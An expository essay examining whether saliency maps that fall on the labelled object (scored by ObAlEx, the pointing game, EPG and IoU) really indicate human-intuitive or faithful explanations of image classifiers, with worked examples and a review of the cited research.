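# Object-aligned explanations as a stand-in for human-intuitive explanations in image classification

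## The claim that a good explanation lies on the object

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. People who build or use classifiers often want to know why a picture received its label, and the usual explanation is a heatmap laid over the picture, bright where the pixels mattered to the label. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", one heatmap might highlight the dog and another the grass. Most people would probably call the map on the dog the better explanation, and a good deal of research on explaining classifiers builds that judgement into the scores it gives explanations.

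Whether the judgement is right depends on what "better" means and where the maps came from. They may come from two different classifiers, one of which does rely on grass. Or they may come from two explanation methods applied to the same classifier, in which case the maps differ because of the methods, not because of the evidence the classifier used.

### How a saliency map is made

A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of a dog with a guitar and got "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. An explanation always concerns one of these classes, so the same photograph can have one map for "Labrador" and a very different one for "electric guitar".

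A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers, each an estimate of how much a pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output. Explanation methods compute these estimates in different ways.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether a classifier was identifying the object or just using its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The places where the probability fell furthest mattered most to the classification. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball".

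Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the class probability for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

Plain input gradients can be computed without making altered copies of the image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how steeply the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. They defined a pixel's saliency as the largest absolute value of this derivative across the colour channels.

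*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the picture. The resulting map tends to show blobs because the grids can be as coarse as 14 by 14 cells.

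These methods do not agree very well. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the regions. They took this as evidence for Grad-CAM because three rival methods had lower correlations with occlusion, between 0.168 and 0.220. But 0.254 is still low. Two respectable methods can rank the regions of the same picture quite differently, and at most one of the rankings can match what the classifier used.

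### The claim in its authors' words

Researchers have expected saliency maps to fall on the object for about as long as the maps have existed. Simonyan and colleagues wrote in 2013 that one can expect the most influential pixels to "correspond to the object location in the image". Three years later Selvaraju and colleagues made this a requirement, writing that a good visual explanation should, among other things, "localize the target category in the image".

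In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020) turned the expectation into a metric called ObAlEx (object aligned explanation). It measures how much of a saliency map lies inside the object mask, the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object. They define saliency outside the mask as "indicative of a classification for the wrong reasons" and saliency inside it as indicative of the right ones. They add that, by checking the explanation against the mask, the metric "imitates human behavior to classify images according to the objects contained". They stipulate this link between the location of saliency and the quality of a reason, and their experiments involve classifiers but no human participants.

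Still, the stipulation is sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like, and LIME highlighted the snow. Checking whether a map stays on the animal would be a good test if every bad reason for a prediction lay in the background like this.

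An explanation can lie on the object even when the model's reason is bad. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image-search results to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned a gender stereotype. Because the face and hair are part of the person in the picture, an alignment score would count the Grad-CAM map as evidence of a good reason.

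### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Plausibility* is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems to a person, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language systems, makes this distinction and adds that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

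*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this information is faithful to the classifier, but no doctor would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis. If another method applied to the same classifier produced a map that highlighted a tumour, doctors would find it convincing, even though it would be wrong about what the classifier uses.

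Real cases are usually a matter of degree. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with its variant Grad-CAM++ on photographs of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. The Grad-CAM++ maps were less faithful to the network. When everything outside the region they marked was hidden, the network's confidence dropped by 97.40% on average, which the paper attributes to the loss of context that the network used. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, and networks can behave oddly on such pictures.

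A map can highlight an object when the classifier gives that object almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they counted as robustness. That is fair if the map is meant to locate the dog, but it doesn't help explain why the network answered "airliner".

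### Four claims in one

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) complains that the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for or which of a user's questions they answer. That may be why the case for object alignment slides so easily between people and classifiers. The short paper by Nguyen and colleagues has something of each: it appeals to how humans classify, calls aligned explanations intuitive, expects them to increase users' trust, and treats them as a sign of right reasons. Stated so that evidence can bear on them, these become four claims:

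1. People's own reasons for a label lie on the object.
2. People judge maps that lie on the object to be better reasons than maps that do not.
3. Maps that lie on the object help people predict what a classifier will do, or check whether it is right.
4. A classifier whose maps lie on the object relies on sound evidence.

Researchers can test the claim about people's own reasons without a classifier. They can track people's eyes while they name what is in a picture, ask them to mark what they based their answer on, or hide parts of the picture and see when people start to fail. The claim gains support if the regions people use fall inside the object mask and cover much of it. It fails if people regularly use context, such as the rails under a train, or if they rely almost entirely on one small part, such as a bird's beak, since the outline of the whole bird would then describe their reason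 poorly. Lago and colleagues already suspect that outlines are too narrow in medicine. They note that people reading scans often consider the anatomy around a lesion, and they suggest eye-tracking to capture this.

People can also approve of a reason they didn't use themselves, so how they judge maps needs a separate experiment. Participants would see several maps for the same picture and label, and rate how good a reason each gives for the label. Ratings that rise with object alignment would support the claim. Ratings unrelated to alignment would refute it, as would a consistent preference for maps that highlight one distinctive part or useful context over maps that cover the whole object. Even clear support would show only that people find object-aligned maps plausible, and would not establish anything about the classifier.

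Whether an explanation helps people should be judged by what they can do with it, not by whether they like it. The natural experiment would give one group aligned maps, another group unaligned maps and a third group no maps, then have everyone predict the classifier's output on new pictures or pick out its errors. The claim holds if the group with aligned maps does best and fails if that group does no better than the others. The case against it is stronger if seeing a map on the object reassures people into accepting a wrong label.

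An early study of the wolf-and-husky classifier suggests that an explanation can be useful without lying on the object. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. So maps that lay off the animal helped people recognize a bad classifier. But the study used a single classifier built to fail, and it had no group that saw aligned maps or one that saw the same pictures twice without maps. It leaves open whether alignment is useful when the classifier is decent.

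The claim about sound evidence concerns only the classifier, so a survey of opinion cannot settle it. Testing it requires classifiers whose evidence is known, for instance because researchers planted a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the class. It would support the claim if classifiers that use a background cue got low alignment while classifiers that ignore it got high alignment, and if highly aligned classifiers kept their accuracy when the background changed. It would count against the claim if a classifier that demonstrably depends on the background still got maps on the object, if training moved the maps onto the object without changing that dependence, or if a highly aligned classifier used a bad cue on the object, as the one for doctors and nurses did.

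None of these claims implies any of the others. It is a problem if people find aligned maps convincing while the classifier relies on something other than the object. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" when the explanation has legal consequences.

### The assumption in recent work

Researchers still make this assumption. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network for each picture to find the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's decision. Penalties on the selected region's area and raggedness favour compact patches, and about 5% of the pixels were enough for a picture of an Entlebucher dog. Suhail et al. compare their results with a transformer network's attention maps on five pictures, without human participants, and conclude that their explanations "better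 align with human intuition". The maps they describe leave out background such as the sea around an aircraft carrier or the text behind a basketball hoop.

The paper's claims about the classifier are better supported than its claim about intuition, because the method checks that the selected pixels preserve the label. The claim about intuition rests on the maps being compact and on the object, and even that support is shaky. The explanation for one picture labelled "basketball" is the hoop alone, which is arguably context for a class named after a ball. Yet when a mask for a picture of a dog also includes the leash, the paper calls this shortcut learning.

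The assumption also appears in how researchers group their metrics. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the pointing game, which checks whether the most salient pixel lies inside the object region, and intersection over union, which divides the overlap of two regions by the area they cover together. According to the survey, these metrics "quantify fidelity via spatial alignment with ground-truth masks", where "fidelity" means faithfulness. But the mask marks where the object is and is the same for any classifier, so someone could get a perfect score on both metrics by tracing the object by hand, without running a classifier.

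Lago and colleagues instead treat overlap with object boxes or masks as a measure of plausibility, and hold that fidelity needs separate tests that alter the model or its input. That classification seems better, but their framework tests plausibility before fidelity because an explanation that fails the plausibility test "may lack meaningful insight" whatever its connection to the model. A method that correctly showed the classifier reading patient information would therefore do badly before anyone had tested its fidelity.

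Objections have become more direct in 2026, mostly from medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that a heatmap may convincingly highlight a lesion even though changing that region barely affects the prediction. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort brain scans into three tumour types, once in the ordinary way and once with an added objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The added objective does not use tumour outlines, yet the maps moved towards the tumours. The pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%.

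Faithfulness did not clearly improve with alignment. The new training did better than the old on a test that restores pixels in order of saliency (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better), but worse on one that deletes them in the same order (0.41 against 0.36, lower being better). Both scored 0.57 on a third test, which removes whole regions. These differences are no larger than the spread between the five rounds of testing, and all the results come from one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. In this case, better alignment was not good evidence of better faithfulness, though the result does not rule out that alignment can sometimes improve it.

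## How object alignment is scored

Researchers score object alignment in several ways, and a map that does well on one score can do badly on another. The pointing game score depends on whether a map's brightest point lies on the object, which can happen even when most of the map's saliency lies elsewhere. In the brain-scan experiment by Akter and colleagues, the maps made after the new training had a pointing game score exactly twice the share of their saliency that lay inside the tumour.

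### ObAlEx step by step

ObAlEx compares two grids of numbers, each the size of the picture. One is the object mask, which gives each pixel a value *a* of 1 on the object and 0 off it. The definition also allows values in between, but Nguyen and colleagues used only 0 and 1 in their experiments. A person or a program can draw the mask. For one of their two datasets, the researchers used Mask R-CNN, a neural network that finds and outlines objects in a picture.

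The other grid is the saliency map, with a value *b* for every pixel, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1. The score is then

ObAlEx = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ sum of *b*

Multiplying by *a* keeps the saliency on the object and sets the rest to zero. The formula then divides what remains by the total saliency in the picture, so a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the saliency lies on the object.

Nguyen and colleagues score a classifier by averaging its map scores over many pictures, giving each picture the same weight. They include only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, because they argue that errors would skew the average. This is partly reasonable, since it is unclear where a map should lie when the label is wrong. But it excludes errors, which often reveal that a classifier relies on bad evidence. For example, if a classifier relies on snow and calls a husky in the snow a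 wolf, that picture is left out of the average. Two classifiers that make different errors are also scored on different pictures.

The choice of scaling can change the score considerably. Dividing every value by the map's highest value leaves the score unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are divided by the same number. Subtracting the lowest value first, so that the map runs from 0 to 1, can change it. For example, suppose the object fills 30 of a picture's 100 cells, and the map has a value of 0.6 on every object cell and 0.2 on every other cell. The object holds 18 of the 32 units of saliency, so the score is 0.56. Subtracting 0.2 from every cell reduces the background to zero and raises the score to 1. The ObAlEx paper does not specify which kind of scaling it uses.

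Some explanation methods also produce negative values, for evidence against the label. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes a new family of explanation methods and compares it with older ones, takes absolute values before scoring, so evidence against the label counts the same as evidence for it. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried ten ways of combining the values for the three colour channels into one positive number per pixel and reported the best result for each explanation method, so the published scores are best cases.

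### The same score under other names

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already proposed much the same formula as ObAlEx in *Score-CAM*, under the name energy-based pointing game (EPG). The EPG score is the saliency inside the object's bounding box, the rectangle around it, divided by the saliency in the whole picture. Apart from the scaling, it differs from ObAlEx only in using a box instead of a mask. Arras and colleagues call the same ratio "relevance mass accuracy", and *Playing the Network Backward* calls it "attribution localization"; both compute it with masks.

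A box is a cruder target than a mask because it includes some background. A map that highlights the grass between a dog's legs gets full credit for that grass if scored against a box, but none if scored against a mask. Wang and colleagues concede that masks would be more accurate and leave them to future work.

A bigger difference is the reason for trusting the score. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes in which 3 to 10 coloured solids stand on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the mask for that question marks the sphere. The grey surface is the same in every scene and carries no information about the answer, so when the network answers correctly, saliency on the surface is probably a fault of the explanation method.

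In photographs, the evidence for a class may lie outside the object. Arras and colleagues point out that a classifier may identify a cow partly by the grassland around it, so scores based on the assumption that the evidence is on the object "could also be misleading". They call evaluations based on object location unreliable for ordinary image classification. ObAlEx applies their ratio to this task, and uses it to judge the classifier rather than the explanation method. Saliency on the background then counts against the classifier, even if it is an error of the explanation method.

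### Hits, overlap and coverage

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They give the explanation method the name of an object in the picture and count a hit if the highest point of the resulting map lies on any instance of that object. A point within 15 pixels of the object also counts, to be fair to methods with coarse maps. The score is the share of hits for each kind of object, averaged over all kinds. Unlike ObAlEx, the pointing game does not account for whether the classifier got the label right.

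Intersection over union (IoU) compares regions, so it requires a threshold on the saliency map, and only pixels above that threshold belong to the salient region. IoU is 1 only if the salient region matches the object exactly, and it falls when the region misses part of the object or extends beyond it.

Shared Interest, a method for comparing saliency maps with regions that people have marked, reports two coverage scores, which are the share of the object that the salient region covers and the share of the salient region that lies on the object. Separate scores can help distinguish a salient region that misses part of the object from one that extends beyond it.

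To see how far the scores can diverge, suppose again that a picture has 100 cells and the object fills 30 of them. The table gives the scores of four maps. The last three columns use a threshold of 0.5.

| Map | EPG score | Pointing game | IoU | Share of object covered | Share of salient region on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on all 30 object cells, 0 elsewhere | 1.00 | hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
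| 1 on one object cell, 0 elsewhere | 1.00 | hit | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1 on every cell | 0.30 | depends on ties | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 on 10 object cells, 0.3 on 40 background cells, 0 elsewhere | 0.43 | hit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The EPG score does not depend on how much of the object the map covers. If the object is a bird, maps of the whole bird, its beak or one tail feather can all score 1. The same is true of ObAlEx. If the map is faithful, a high score rules out most reliance on the background, but it does not show which part of the object the classifier relied on.

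One could see this as a strength. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, whereas a trained classifier may well rely on only part of it. A map that accurately showed that part would then get a low IoU. But if "object-aligned" is supposed to mean that the map matches the outline a person would draw around the object, the EPG score can't establish that.

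The choice between the two can also change which explanation method scores better. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method, Excitation Backprop, which traces a class score back through the network's positive connections. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves mainly what sets elephants apart. On one network and a set of everyday photographs, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain version 79.3%. They then used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet pictures. They counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the true box was below 0.5. On this test the contrastive version did worse, with 57.0% of its boxes wrong against 38.7%. They explain that the contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

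In the last map in the table, the ten brightest cells are on the object, but faint saliency across 40 background cells totals 12 units, against 9 for the object. The pointing game therefore registers a hit, while the EPG score is below one half. *G-CAME* (2023) reports a similar disagreement in a comparison of two methods for explaining object detectors, which are networks that find objects as well as name them. With D-RISE, the older method, the most salient pixel fell inside the right box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the saliency did. With G-CAME, the figures were 98% and more than 65%. Judged by the pointing game alone, the two methods would seem fairly close.

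Changing the threshold can change the scores even when the map stays the same. At a threshold of 0.5, the salient region of this map is the ten bright cells, all on the object, and the IoU is 0.33. At 0.2, the region also includes the haze, so the IoU drops to 0.14 and the share of the region on the object falls from 1 to 0.2.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended pointing game that checks all the pixels above a threshold, because earlier researchers had found the original game too forgiving. Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored higher than the paper's own method when the pixels above the threshold held less than 67% of the map's total saliency, and lower when they held more.

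Arras and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold with a second score, relevance rank accuracy. For an object of 30 cells, the score is the share of the map's 30 most salient cells that lie on the object. The hazy map scores a third, since only ten object cells have any saliency and the other 20 cells in the top 30 are background.

Researchers still use these measures. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) report the pointing game for image classification and average IoU for the related task of dividing a picture into labelled regions. They test faithfulness separately.

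### Scores that come from chance

A map with the same value everywhere contains no information, but its EPG score equals the fraction of the picture the object fills, so it would score 0.30 for an object filling 30% of the picture and 0.80 for one filling 80%. Large objects therefore raise the score by chance. An ObAlEx average of 0.6 could be well above chance on pictures of distant birds but no better than chance on close-ups of dogs. The ObAlEx formula does not correct for object size, and the paper does not report how large the objects were. Reporting their average size next to the score would let readers judge it.

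Wang and colleagues noticed that objects often fill most of an ImageNet picture, so they dropped every picture in which the object took up more than half. This caps the chance score at 50% but doesn't eliminate it. In their test of eight explanation methods on 500 pictures, plain gradients scored 41.3% and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, scored 36.3%. If the boxes filled 35% of the picture on average, those methods barely beat an empty map, but the 50% limit doesn't establish that average.

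Photographers create a similar problem for the pointing game by putting their subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues tested pointing at the centre of every picture, with no classifier or saliency map. This scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, a standard collection of 4,952 everyday photographs, and 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded.

Some explanation methods did no better than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scored 69.5% on VOC. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back from the output to the pixels. It scored 68.1% on one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Plain gradients scored 78.6% on the same network, only 9.1 points above the centre baseline.

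Since the game is trivial when one large object dominates the picture, Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the named objects fill less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present. On this subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO. Gradients scored 59.8% on VOC, which put them 17 points ahead of the centre, compared with 9 points on all the pictures. *There and Back Again* (2020) reports results on both the difficult subset and all the pictures. The baseline is still high on the difficult subset of VOC, partly because it uses boxes with a margin around them.

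### Ties favour coarse maps

The rules of the pointing game also don't specify which cell counts as the most salient when all are tied, as in the empty map. Quantus, a software package that many researchers use to compute these scores, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object, so an empty map scores a hit on every picture.

The rule benefits coarse maps as well as empty ones. LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP, give every pixel in a patch the same value. *Playing the Network Backward* found that the top value in their maps typically covered more than 1,000 of the picture's roughly 50,000 pixels. If a corner of that patch touches the object, the map gets a hit, even if most of the patch is background. A method that scores each pixel separately usually has a single highest pixel, so only that pixel can produce a hit.

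The paper tested how much this matters on 565 ImageNet pictures, using pixel masks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It replaced the lenient rule with the chance that a pixel drawn at random from those tied for the highest score lies on the object. KernelSHAP fell from 0.961 to 0.833 and LIME from 0.897 to 0.693. A pixel-level version of LRP stayed at 0.873, so it moved from behind both patch methods to first place.

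That comparison may slightly disadvantage fine-grained maps, since a single noisy pixel can decide the result. The paper therefore also reports scores after averaging every map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels before finding the highest point. With this averaging, the LRP version rose to 0.968 and KernelSHAP scored 0.903. So KernelSHAP's original lead in this test came from how the software breaks ties, not from locating objects more accurately.

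### How much depends on the explanation method

An object-alignment score can change while the classifier stays the same, so a lower score does not by itself show that the classifier used less sound evidence. In the same tests on ViT-B/16, plain gradients put 41.1% of their saliency on the object, and the best older method put 64.4% there. In the paper's own method, a temperature setting controls how tightly the saliency gathers on the strongest paths through the network. Near the settings the paper selected for good localization, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the score from 0.723 to 0.461.

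The maps with the higher localization score were less faithful to the network in a test that deletes the most salient pixels first. The settings chosen for localization scored 7.48 and the best LRP method scored 6.43, where lower is better. According to the paper, the broader maps also highlight features of the surroundings that the network used, while sharper maps "can remove network-relevant evidence outside the mask".

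Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Wang and colleagues reported an EPG score of 63.7% for their own method, Score-CAM, far above Grad-CAM++ at 49.3% and Grad-CAM at 48.1%. *Shap-CAM* (2022) repeated the comparison with the same type of network, VGG-16, on 2,000 random ImageNet pictures, and Score-CAM scored 40.10%, Grad-CAM++ 40.16% and Grad-CAM 39.95%. *SS-CAM* (2020) also used 2,000 random pictures and describes its margins as small.

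The choice of pictures doesn't seem to explain the difference, because it should have had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues left out the largest objects, which lowers the score a map can get by chance, and *Shap-CAM* mentions no such filter. Perhaps the two teams computed or scaled the maps differently. Whatever the reason, a 14-point lead disappeared in a replication, so the original ranking deserves little weight.

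Nguyen and colleagues partly anticipate this. They describe ObAlEx as a relative metric that depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, and they intend it for following one classifier through training with the explanation method held fixed. This is the most defensible way to use it, because it removes differences between explanation methods and, if the images stay the same, differences in object size. But the explanation method may not be equally faithful before and after training.

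### What the ObAlEx experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments on three networks pretrained on ImageNet and present detailed results for one, VGG16. They made the maps with occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

The first dataset, Dogs vs. Cats, had 3,000 pictures, 1,500 of each animal. The researchers used 70% for training and the rest for testing. They generated the masks with Mask R-CNN, checked 200 by eye and judged 91% of those accurate, so for roughly one picture in eleven the score may compare the map with an inaccurate mask.

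The researchers first trained only the output layer for ten epochs (passes through the training pictures) so that the network could answer "dog" or "cat". In each run, they then trained one of four sets of layers for ten more epochs: the dense layers at the end of the network, which turn visual patterns into a decision; the last two blocks of convolutional layers, which detect complex patterns; the first three blocks, which detect simpler ones; or all the layers.

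When Nguyen and colleagues trained either the dense layers or the last two convolutional blocks, accuracy on dogs and cats stayed flat over the ten epochs. The ObAlEx score changed, and with every explanation method it ended higher when they trained the last two blocks than when they trained the dense layers. Training the whole network gave results similar to training the last two blocks, while training the first three blocks gave results similar to training only the dense layers. They conclude that the score showed an improvement that accuracy did not, since a developer who looked only at accuracy would have stopped training.

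The agreement between explanation methods is the best part of this evidence. Grad-CAM builds its maps from the last convolutional layer, so retraining that layer might change the maps without much changing what the network relies on. But occlusion and LIME, which alter the image and record the output, gave the same result, so the network's behaviour probably did change.

The size of the change is less certain. Because LIME is slow, the researchers scored only 50 pictures per epoch, after finding that the average had stabilized by that number. They call the difference between the training strategies significant but report no statistical test. *Playing the Network Backward* gives margins of error of about ±0.02 for the same kind of score on 565 pictures. With 50 pictures whose scores varied as much, the margin would be nearly ±0.07. Comparisons between epochs would be more precise than that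 if the researchers reused the same 50 pictures each time.

It is also unclear what the network gained. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture where the Grad-CAM map moved towards the animal, and they write that the network now uses more important features, such as the face. The score cannot support this claim about the face, because saliency on the animal's back would have raised it just as much. Even if the network now uses better features, it did not classify more of the test pictures correctly.

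The second dataset consisted of 60 pictures from each of the 101 categories in Caltech 101, which comes with hand-drawn masks. One VGG16 network was trained on the ordinary pictures and another on copies with random pixels in place of the background, which were meant to force the network to use the object. The network trained on the altered pictures had a clearly higher ObAlEx score with Grad-CAM maps, but lower accuracy.

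The abstract's claim that training can improve a network's focus "without decreasing their accuracy" fits the dog and cat results but not this experiment. The researchers plausibly infer that the network trained on ordinary pictures used more of the background. Its higher accuracy may mean that the background contained useful evidence, or that the random pixels were so unlike real scenery that the network trained on them did poorly on normal photographs. Testing each network on both ordinary and altered pictures could help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only one accuracy curve per network.

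The experiments show that training can change the score, sometimes without changing accuracy. However, people only drew or checked the masks, and no participants judged any map, so it remains an assumption that the score measures how intuitive an explanation is. *G-CAME* makes the same assumption when it describes the pointing game as "a human evaluation metric", although the calculation needs only a saliency map and a box.

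## Whether pointing at the object gives a reason for the class

Suppose an explanation method is perfectly faithful and a classifier's maps lie entirely on the object. A user who sees the maps can conclude that the classifier relied on the object, not the background. But the user still might not know why the classifier assigned that label, and might not accept the reason if they did.

### Where and what

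A classifier might label anything red "apple". Given a photograph of a red apple on a wooden table, it would rely only on the apple's pixels, so a faithful map would get a perfect alignment score. But redness is a bad reason for the label, and the classifier would also label a fire engine "apple". A better classifier that relied on the apple's roundness and skin texture might have nearly the same map.

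In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) objects that saliency maps in general reveal where a model focuses but not "what it perceives". This limitation comes from how the methods work. When occlusion covers part of the apple with a grey square, it removes that part's colour, texture and outline at once, so a drop in the probability of "apple" could come from losing any of them. To test whether colour matters, someone could turn the apple green or show the classifier a red ball.

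Fel's answer is CRAFT, a method that extracts the concepts a classifier uses and estimates how important each one is. For the apple classifier, it might find a set of image patches whose only common feature is redness. Someone still has to look at the patches and work out what they share. Fel finds that concept-based methods implicitly use saliency methods to estimate importance, so CRAFT doesn't make saliency methods obsolete.

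It is still useful to know which part of an image a classifier uses. Even Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues against explaining opaque models after the fact, accepts that saliency maps can help determine which parts the classifier leaves out.

Masks of an object's parts would partly solve the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that a network that tells squares from circles might use the whole square, its straight lines or only its corners. Corners have a location, so a faithful map would show that the network used them, even though a score based on the outline of the whole square would not. But no mask can separate an apple's redness from the texture of its skin, because both cover the whole apple.

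### One region for rival labels

To illustrate another problem, Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the pattern of saliency gives no more reason to classify the picture as a husky than as a flute.

She expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges regardless of the class. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, so readers may be impressed by a map that highlights the dog without learning that the maps for other labels look just like it. The maps could even be identical for every class while the classifier was always wrong.

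One photograph can't establish how often explanations for different labels highlight the same object. That frequency depends on the explanation method and the labels. In Ribeiro and colleagues' picture of a dog with a guitar, the explanations for "Labrador" and "electric guitar" can highlight different objects. But for "husky" and "malamute", two similar breeds of sled dog, even a method that separates labels well could highlight the same animal.

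A contrastive map addresses this by explaining the score for "husky" minus the score for "flute", rather than the score for "husky" alone. With Grad-CAM, this means subtracting the "flute" map from the "husky" map before negative values are set to zero. This works because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. If the two maps are identical, the contrastive map is blank, which at least shows that the method has found no region favouring "husky" over "flute".

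Another reply is to replace the object mask with a mask of the part that matters, such as a bird's beak. This works if people know which part matters, but the relevant part changes depending on which other class the object is being compared with. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so drawing a separate mask for each pair on every image is impractical.

People may not know the right part in advance either. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* shows two pacemaker models that most people, including most expert cardiologists, have difficulty telling apart. The saliency map highlights the feature that distinguishes them most clearly, and according to the paper, people find it easy to tell them apart once someone points this feature out. A map that highlighted the whole pacemaker would have had a better IoU with the device, but it would not have shown the cardiologists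 which feature to look for.

### Why a husky, and compared with what?

Someone who asks "why a husky?" may already see that the picture shows a dog and want to know why it isn't a malamute. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) sorts such questions using a Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy. The *reference frame* is pointwise if the question is about one label alone, and contrastive if it asks why one label applies rather than another. The *granularity* is the level of detail, from a single class such as "husky" up to a group such as "dog".

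An invented example shows how much the answer can change. A classifier is given a picture of a blue-eyed husky in snow, and it adds up contributions from four regions of the picture to score each breed. Malamutes have brown eyes, and the training pictures show huskies and malamutes in snow but beagles mostly on lawns.

| Region | Husky | Malamute | Beagle | Husky minus malamute | Husky minus beagle | Sum of the three breeds |
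|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rest of head | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Body | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Snow | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Share on the dog | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

For "why a dog?", *Rethinking Saliency Maps* adds up the scores of all the classes in the group, as in the last column. The head and body, including the eyes, account for 86% of the total, so a map of the whole animal is a reasonable answer. For "why a husky and not a malamute?", everything the breeds share cancels out and only the eyes remain. A map of the whole dog would be a poor answer to this question, although it and a map of the eyes would both have perfect alignment scores.

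"Why a husky?" falls in between. The map covers most of the dog but does not show that the eyes are what distinguishes a husky from a malamute. When the alternative is a beagle, two fifths of the difference comes from the snow. The same classifier on the same picture therefore scores 1.00 against a malamute and 0.60 against a beagle, and the lower score reveals a dependence on snow that the malamute comparison hides.

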